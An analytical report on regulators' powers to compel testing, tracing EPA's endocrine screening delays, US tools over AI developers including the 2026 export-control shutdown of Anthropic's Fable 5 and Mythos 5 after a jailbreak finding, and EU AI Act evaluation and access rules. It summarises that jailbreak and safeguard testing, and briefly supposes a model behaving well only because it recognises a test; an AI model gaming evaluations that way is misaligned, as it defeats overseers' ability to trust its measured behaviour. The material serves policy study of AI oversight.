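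Unfinished test methods delayed the NRC by six months and EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program by most of a decade. Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that mimic, block or otherwise interfere with hormones. In August 1996 Congress told EPA to screen all pesticide chemicals for such effects in humans and to have the programme running by August 1999. Congress also let EPA order the tests but required "appropriate validated test systems", and EPA had none ready.

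An advisory committee that EPA set up in October 1996 proposed two tiers of testing. Tier 1 would screen for chemicals that might interact with the estrogen, androgen or thyroid systems. Tier 2 would establish whether the interaction does any harm and at what dose. Estrogen was the only hormone Congress had named, and the committee added the androgen and thyroid systems.

EPA missed the 1999 deadline, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. In a January 2001 settlement, EPA agreed to use its best efforts to validate nearly all the Tier 1 tests by the end of 2003. It finished in October 2009, almost six years late, according to *EPA’s Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Should Establish Management Controls* (2011), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General.

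Validation had to establish that each test was relevant, meaning that it could detect chemicals that act on the hormone in question, and reliable, meaning that it gave the same result when someone repeated it. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Announcing the Availability of the Tier 1* (2009) describes five stages:

1. EPA reviewed the science behind a proposed test and drafted a protocol.
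2. Laboratories tried the protocol on selected chemicals, refined it and measured how much the results varied.
3. Several independent laboratories ran the same chemicals under the same protocol to see whether their results agreed.
4. Outside experts reviewed the evidence.
5. EPA accepted the test for regulatory use.

EPA had expected the second and third stages to take no more than a year each. One example of the delays is the estrogen receptor binding test, which uses material from rat uteruses to measure how strongly a chemical attaches to the receptor. EPA first hoped to validate the test with existing data, but an expert panel found those data insufficient, so EPA started a study across several laboratories in August 2002. It later expected to finish the study and its peer review by October 2004. Some laboratories could not produce reasonable results, equipment failed, and EPA had trouble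 with contracts. The test was not ready until April 2009, and EPA had postponed the date in nine of its eleven updates to the group that sued.

EPA also gave up on a frog thyroid test in 2003 and had to develop a replacement. A manager told the EPA Office of Inspector General that the programme did not understand how much work validation would take until years after it signed the settlement.

EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Timeline* (2024) records that the agency took public comment on how it would choose chemicals, the draft list and its procedures for issuing orders. Such rounds of comment commonly delay rulemaking, but managers told the auditors that the late list of chemicals had not slowed the programme, because screening could not begin without validated tests.

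An agency that is waiting for a better test can often act on the evidence it already has. Between August 1999 and September 2009, EPA regulated 79 pesticides because of their endocrine effects, out of 1,095 that went through its ordinary reviews. It did this without using the new programme.

### What the first orders asked for

EPA issued its first orders, covering 67 chemicals, between late October 2009 and February 2010. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program; Tier 1 Screening Order Issuing Announcement* (2009) gave recipients two years to deliver the data. The full set had 11 tests, five using cells or material from cells and six using live rats, frogs or fish.

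Companies had 90 days to say whether they would run the tests, join a shared study, rely on existing data or give up their registration. If a pesticide maker failed to comply, EPA had to issue a notice of suspension, which became final after 30 days unless someone affected asked for a hearing. The hearing could decide only whether the company had failed to comply, not whether the test was worthwhile. Companies without a registration faced fines of up to $25,000 a day.

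*News from the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program* (2015), by EPA officials Cowles and Dix, reports that EPA sent 762 orders, 237 to pesticide makers and 525 to makers of "inert" ingredients, the solvents and other additives in pesticide products. EPA first planned to make an inert manufacturer run the tests unless it stopped selling the chemical altogether. After public comment, EPA let these companies comply by stopping sales only for pesticide use, and most did. Manufacturers of seven of the nine inert chemicals opted out, and companies cancelled eight of the 58 pesticides, which left 52 chemicals to screen.

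An order can thus remove a product from one market without producing any data about it. That may be enough for a regulator worried about that market, but it is less useful if people keep using the same chemical elsewhere.

### What happened to the results

The long validation seems to have produced usable data. EPA reviewed 504 sets of test results, and Cowles and Dix list only three tests as unacceptable. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP) Tier 1 Assessments* summarizes the conclusions the agency announced in June 2015. EPA found no evidence of interaction with the hormone systems for 20 chemicals. Another 14 showed possible interaction, but EPA already knew enough to conclude that they posed no risk. It recommended Tier 2 tests for the remaining 18, including DCPA.

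The programme then stalled. By 2021 EPA had not ordered any of the wildlife tests its scientists had recommended for 17 of those pesticides, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA’s Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021). EPA had also published a second list of 109 chemicals without ordering any tests on them, although Congress had directed it to issue 25 orders a year. One employee told the auditors that managers had instructed staff to act as if the programme had lost its funding, although it was still funded.

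EPA also changed how it judged the results after it had seen them. The auditors had warned EPA in 2011 to settle its criteria before the data arrived, and it did so that year. But after the 2015 recommendations, managers had the 17 pesticides reassessed under a different approach that had not gone through public comment or outside scientific review. The draft reassessment concluded that none of them needed the wildlife tests. EPA did not reassess the 35 chemicals for which it had recommended no wildlife tests, and the auditors said this could look biased. An agency that ordered an AI test and set the pass mark after seeing the developer's score would invite the same suspicion.

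The 52 screened chemicals equalled about 4% of the pesticides registered in 2020, and Cowles and Dix estimated that screening the 10,000 chemicals the programme might cover could take decades. Meanwhile, the tests were becoming outdated. In 2015 EPA proposed replacing three of the 11 tests with automated cell tests and a computer model. One of the three, the receptor binding test, had been ready for only six years. Cowles and Dix reported that 35% of its results on 23 reference chemicals did not match the expected outcome. They were promoting the replacement, but if the figure is right, the test was rather unreliable despite years of validation.

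EPA (2024) attributes the programme's slow progress partly to a lack of fast, cheap test methods and partly to weak support from its own leaders and repeated White House proposals to eliminate the programme's budget. The dates support both explanations. Missing methods account for most of the delay before 2009, but they can't explain why EPA failed to order tests it had already validated.

A coalition sued EPA in 2022. In October 2023 EPA announced final decisions on human hormone effects for the 52 chemicals and a plan to collect further data through its ordinary pesticide reviews (EPA 2023). It already had adequate estrogen and androgen data for 86 of 403 conventional pesticides, and it named 30 others as priorities for new data. In autumn 2024 it returned to the FIFRA power it had held since 1978 and sent data call-ins to the makers of 24 pesticides (EPA 2025). In August 2026 it was still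 tracking the responses.

### What the faster schemes share

The agencies that regulate pesticides, drugs, devices and reactors can each withdraw a permission that the company needs. The threat of losing it discourages refusal without a long fight over fines, as long as the company believes the agency will act. AMVAC, for example, had little reason to hurry until 2022. NHTSA has no such permission to withdraw and relies on fines, which are probably enough to make a company fill in a crash report but might not be enough to make it run an expensive test that could end sales of its main product. An AI regulator without a licensing power would be in NHTSA's position.

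The quicker schemes also use established test methods. FDA could rely on the randomized trial, which already existed, and EPA can name published guidelines in a pesticide call-in. The endocrine programme suggests that an AI regulator should start validating the tests it expects to need well before it has a reason to order them.

Finally, these agencies know from registrations, approvals and licences who should receive an order, whereas EPA has to search for the makers of an industrial chemical. NHTSA had no list of licence holders but could still identify 108 companies.

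## What US federal agencies can compel from AI developers now

Congress has not given any federal agency the kind of power over frontier models that EPA has over chemicals. An agency that regulates a particular product can sometimes regulate the AI inside it. FDA, for example, could order surveillance of an AI system sold as a medical device. Those schemes don't cover general-purpose models, so officials have relied on laws written for other purposes and on agreements that developers are free to leave.

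The closest thing to a test order is a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. To get one, the FTC must first accuse the developer of breaking the law. The table shows whether the government could use each power or agreement to make a developer run a specified new test.

| Power or agreement | What the government can get | New test? |
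|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reports, records and inspections | Probably not |
| FTC section 6(b) order | Written answers and reports | No |
| FTC consent order | Whatever the company accepts in a settlement, including regular tests | Yes, after an alleged violation |
| CAISI agreement | Access to models before release | Only if the developer agrees |
| June 2026 framework | Up to 30 days' early access to models with advanced hacking ability | Only if the developer agrees |
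| September 2026 accord | A promise of internal checks and outside audits | No legal duty |
| Export-control letter | A halt to foreign access | No, but the developer may test to get the halt lifted |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to let the government make private industry supply what the country needed in an emergency. President Biden applied it to AI in an executive order of October 2023. The order covered companies developing models above a computing threshold, which for most models was 10^26 operations in training. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about the training and how they protected the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

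The order was closer to a demand for existing test results, although *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) describes it as a requirement to test. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency that houses CAISI, to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report whatever relevant tests they had chosen to run.

In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. A company would have told BIS whether it was training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Trump thereby gave up a way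 to find the kind of risk that alarmed his officials in 2026.

In May 2026 the White House was considering a review system for new models. Ball and Frazier examined the DPA's main powers and found no clear basis for making such a system mandatory. Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defence. Title III offers loan guarantees and grants for critical materials. Title VII, which BIS relied on for its proposed rule, contains various administrative provisions. One lets the government obtain information from companies by taking testimony and inspecting their books, records and property, typically to find weak points in defence supply chains. Ball and Frazier argue that forcing a developer to submit a model for vetting would use this minor part of the law for a purpose it was never meant to serve. They also dismiss, more briefly, the Communications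 Act of 1934 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main law behind US sanctions, as grounds for mandatory review.

Their argument is strong against a test order but weaker against a demand for existing results, because a demand for red-team reports fits fairly well within a power to obtain information. An official could go further and argue that a model is property and that testing it is a way of inspecting it. Even if a court agreed, the government's own staff would have to run the tests, so the order would be an access order rather than a test order.

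Title I might also let the government make a developer accept a paid contract to test its own model. The government would have to tie the contract to a specific defence need, and Ball and Frazier doubt that general vetting serves one.

### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to file reports or answer specific questions in writing, under oath if it wishes. The FTC doesn't have to suspect anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies whose AI chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Among other things, it asked how they measured, tested and monitored harm to children and teenagers.

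The FTC can issue these orders fairly easily. The September 2025 orders went to fewer than ten companies, so the FTC did not need clearance from the White House budget office. Turning the answers into findings takes longer. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to describe their AI investments and partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later.

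A section 6(b) order is a request for information, so a company that has never tested how its chatbot responds to a distressed teenager can comply by saying so. The FTC could still compare that answer with the company's public safety claims, and an agency with the power to order tests could cite it to show why one was needed. The statutory fine for ignoring an order is only $100 a day, before adjustment for inflation, and starts 30 days after the FTC gives notice of the default. The FTC can also ask a court to compel an answer.

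The FTC can get a company to run new tests through a consent order, a settlement that often lasts 20 years and carries civil penalties for each violation. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for five years and to assess the accuracy of any similar system it later used, both before deployment and at least once a year afterwards.

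An AI developer could end up under similar terms if it advertised safeguards without evidence that they worked. But the FTC needs a violation to allege, and if the company won't settle, the FTC has to win its case and issue a specific order. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to adopt a reasonable data-security programme, because the order set no standard clear enough to enforce. An order to "test adequately for misuse" could fail for the same reason.

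### What developers have agreed to

The government gets much better evidence from voluntary agreements than from any of these powers. Developers frequently give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. CAISI can then run capability tests without the model refusing. Testers from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet available to the public.

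CAISI is fragile. It lacks permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware notes, and as of May 2026 the bills that would grant it had not passed. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order meant to make the government's early access to new AI models more regular. It allows up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in a May draft. Trump put off signing that draft after objections from industry and from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

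Under the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmarking process that looks only at cyber capabilities. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies and may then give the government access to the model. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get the model early and can use it to strengthen their defences. The order's 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to the other trusted partners, not before public release as news reports sometimes say, so the public may wait longer.

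Section 3(c) of the order bars reading that part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, but it does not prevent agencies from using other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require licences for two models.

The White House reviewed the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4 and reportedly had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the thresholds and the list of trusted partners remained secret, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The NSA may have good reason to hide a test of hacking ability, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. Keeping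 the basic terms secret is harder to defend, because a small developer that was not at the meeting can't tell from any public document whether its next model is near the threshold.

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It says each company should set controls on its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check again, and give oversight to an independent committee of its board. The accord creates no legal requirement, although Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so two developers could both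 honour it while running tests that can't be compared.

### How Commerce shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

Fable 5 had already undergone voluntary testing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations helped the company attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch. No tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful help.

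Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. Officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly heard about the finding from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce uses these letters to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a given export. They take effect immediately, without a draft rule or public comment. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

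Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person, including foreign users living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic reportedly had less than ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide.

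Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, and people close to the government gave differing reasons. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* that another company's jailbreak had alarmed the administration, which had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Sacks emphasized the safeguards. In the account Rozenshtein quotes, a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could turn Fable 5 into a working cyber weapon, and Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

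Whether testing could end the ban depends on which of these was the real reason. Anthropic could repair faulty safeguards and prove that the repair worked, but no test of Fable 5 could end the ban if the weakness was in the government's own computers.

Anthropic complied but disputed the facts. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. After reviewing a report that it believed was behind the letter, Anthropic described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. It said the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic warned that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop new releases across the industry.

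Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, as long as a statute set out a fair and transparent process. Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties.

The government and Anthropic were partly arguing about different kinds of test, whose findings can both be true. Amazon had run a safeguard test and shown that a protection failed. Anthropic replied with a capability comparison, which suggested that the failure gave an attacker nothing new.

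### The repair, the government's test and the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that he had found the safeguards appropriate, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, probably because only vetted organizations could use it.

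Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's own account of the tests that followed. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities from the Amazon report. Many less capable models could also find them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

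The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 would resist others.

Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The company gives no score and doesn't describe CAISI's method, and it had an obvious interest in the result. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying publicly that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

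On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In the withdrawal letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity (The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). In the same letter, Commerce kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Frenkel and Swanson, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*).

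Anthropic also publicly promised to give the government expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to assign technical staff to work with the government's testers and to provide computing power for their tests. An agency with the power to order access could have openly demanded much the same thing.

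### Whether Commerce had the authority

Bloomberg published Lutnick's June 12 letter four days after he sent it, which let lawyers check its citations. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with them. Lutnick cited an export regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, that covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But he restricted access for foreign persons from every country, including allies, and identified no military-intelligence use. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security.

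Letting someone use a model may not even count as exporting it. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Fable 5 users see only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

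Commerce could reply in two ways. First, it could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on huge numbers of its answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has warned about. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that the same reasoning would make object code a controlled release, which it is not. Second, Commerce could treat individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build something export law covers, such as hacking tools. Rozenshtein considers that arguable, but Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, not particular answers.

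Rozenshtein thinks Commerce had a plausible legal framework but stretched it. The weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when someone uses the model online. A control on the weights alone would therefore not affect ordinary users but would restrict Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might need to fix the safeguards. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export law unprecedented.

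On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Commerce whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before identifying an emerging technology for control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and whether Commerce had judged every comparable model by the same standard.

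Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He said "is informed" letters do not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He also denied that a phone call from Jassy had prompted the decision, saying it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). But if CAISI found even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, as Anthropic says, it is unclear whose evaluation justified shutting the models down.

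Courts can review export-control letters on fewer grounds than most agency orders, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA, including its provisions on judicial review. A company can usually challenge an agency order under *Chenery* because the agency explained it badly, but to challenge an export-control letter, it generally has to show that the agency exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

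Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the directive set aside. Its software developers in Canada had lost access to the models, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. It also planned to seek an early order blocking enforcement. Anthropic did not take part in the case.

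Legion dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the restrictions (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7), so the court never ruled on whether the letter was lawful. A stop order that lasts 18 days can take effect and end before a judge rules on it.

Anthropic might also have argued that the government was punishing it. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models, and after the June letter Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated publicly. In August a federal judge in California called the label unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. But Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit later ruled that national security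 concerns justified excluding Anthropic's models.

### Testing to get a product back

Commerce stopped Anthropic's product without ordering the company to run any tests. The stoppage gave Anthropic a strong reason to test quickly. Within 18 days, the company reproduced Amazon's findings on other models, built and measured a new classifier, and had CAISI examine its safeguards. By comparison, EPA takes at least six months just to prepare a test order.

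Commerce saved time partly by skipping the work that makes a test order fair and useful. Lutnick gave no statement of need like the one EPA has to write, and he didn't name a test or a result that would satisfy him. Nearly a week into the ban, the four House members were still asking what criteria he would use to lift it.

He had no accepted scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry lacks one and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. With such a scale in advance, the government could at least have told Anthropic what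 it had to disprove.

The ban was also far more disruptive than a test would have been. It cut off Fable 5's users, as well as the allied governments and companies that were using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems. That disruption was reasonable if the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks believed, because leaving the model available during a test would have been worse. But if Anthropic was right about the other models, an attacker could have switched to one of those.

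On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI complied without an order but said such a process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers".

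Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under the voluntary June framework. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow it. The framework therefore depends partly on an export power that courts may not uphold.

That power also works best on companies like Anthropic, which run their models on servers they control and can switch them off. Export rules generally exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a letter sent three days later may not legally apply to the model, and it could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

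## What the European Union can compel from AI developers

Unlike US federal agencies, the European Union has a law written for general-purpose AI models, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on them since August 2, 2026. The Office can examine a model itself, and the Commission can make a developer withdraw it from the European market. But no article of the Act lets either of them choose a test and make the developer run it.

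The table lists the main provisions in the order the Commission would normally use them. (The Act gives some powers to the Commission and others to the AI Office, but it treats the Office as part of the Commission, so the difference rarely matters.)

| Provision | What it provides | Who would run a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | A standing duty to evaluate the most advanced models | The developer, using tests it chooses |
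| Article 91 | Documents and written answers | Nobody |
| Article 92 | Access to the model | The Commission or experts it appoints |
| Article 93 | Corrective steps, or removal from the EU market | Nobody, though a developer might test to get its model back |
| Article 101 | Fines | Nobody |

### The developer's own duty to test

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 of the AI Act adds duties for the most advanced models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the main threshold in President Biden's executive order.

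*The EU AI Act* (2024), a chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the extra duties. The developer must evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, handle and report serious incidents, and protect the model against hackers. Systemic risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

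European law therefore already requires frontier developers to test, without anyone having to issue an order. Article 55 calls for standardized methods that reflect the state of the art but doesn't name any. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail, and developers can sign it to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it by May 2026, but Meta had not, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). A developer that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way and can expect more requests for information.

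Developers still make the most important decisions in a test. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that they decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose that they made these choices. A chemical company that EPA has ordered to follow a numbered OECD guideline has much less discretion.

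### Requests for information

Under *Article 91*, the Commission may ask a developer for the documents the Act requires the developer to keep, or for any additional information needed to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission doesn't have to explain what is wrong with the information it already has, whereas EPA must do so in a statement of need.

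An official might try to get a test run by asking for a score that the developer could supply only by testing. The phrase "any additional information" is broad enough for the official to argue that it covers such a score, but I would not expect that argument to succeed.

The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself when the developer's answers to an Article 91 request are insufficient, which suggests that such a request covers only what the developer already knows or can write down.

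### Evaluations by the Commission

*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model, after consulting a board of member states' representatives, to check whether the developer is complying if the information it has supplied is not enough. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the EU, "in particular" after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Christoph treats the alert as a condition, but "in particular" suggests that the Office can investigate without one.

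The Office can use either ground without first showing that the model is dangerous. In that respect, Article 92 resembles the ground for testing that Congress gave EPA in 2016.

The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, but this power does not let it order the developer to run tests. The request must state the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusal.

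### Corrective measures and fines

*Article 93* lets the Commission request these measures where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU
- steps to reduce a risk, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

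The first item leaves out Article 55, so the Commission can't use it to make a developer improve its evaluations. The second item may not let the Commission do this either, because a developer could fairly object that a test measures a risk without reducing it.

These powers are worded as requests, but *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a requested measure, refuses access, fails to answer a request for information or breaks the relevant rules of the Act. The maximum fine for each is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet.

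Other accounts give different figures for the fines. Christoph puts the maximum fine for refusing information or access at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such tier. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) gives a range of up to 7% of turnover, which is the maximum for practices the Act bans.

Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until a company complies, but it sets no rate for them. A developer that refuses access might therefore face a single large fine instead of one that keeps growing.

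### Pressing a developer to run a test

The Commission still has ways to get a particular test done. It could open a case under Article 101, arguing that a developer's evaluation fell short of the state of the art, and the developer might then run a better test to avoid a fine. But the Commission would have to prove what the state of the art required at the time, and experts often disagree about that.

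A settlement might be quicker. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer under the Act. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A developer could promise to add a safeguard and test it every month, much as Rite Aid agreed to test its facial recognition when it settled with the FTC. The Commission can't impose such terms, but it can give the developer reason to accept them.

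The EU could also restrict a model and let the developer work out how to prove that it is safe. The US Commerce Department did roughly this to Anthropic in June 2026, and the approach would have the same drawbacks in the EU.

### What an access decision must contain

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, sets out the practical details. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including the time limit. It may also set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model must respond and how many requests it must handle. These requirements matter because testing an AI agent can involve thousands of calls to the model, and a slow connection could make the test take weeks or lower the agent's score.

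The access may include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is working. It may include every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more. The developer must also make sure that no technical or other constraint seriously impedes the evaluation.

The access the Commission needs depends on the test. For a safeguard test, it mostly needs the model as customers get it, through the application programming interface (API) that other software uses to send the model requests. For a capability test, it needs a version that does not refuse requests, and it might want the weights to train the model further. For a propensity test, looking inside the model could help show whether it behaves well only because it has recognized the test.

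The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would record the evaluation, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. However, logs help a developer notice when a model is doing something dangerous, such as attacking a computer outside the test. If the Commission has the logs turned off, it should keep equally good records itself.

The regulation doesn't require the Commission to describe its test in the decision or to set a pass mark. The access only has to suit the objectives of the evaluation. This saves the Commission much of the work of an EPA order, since it doesn't have to write a protocol that another laboratory can follow. It can also change its approach if early results are puzzling. But the developer can't object to a bad method before the test begins.

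### Outside experts and urgent measures

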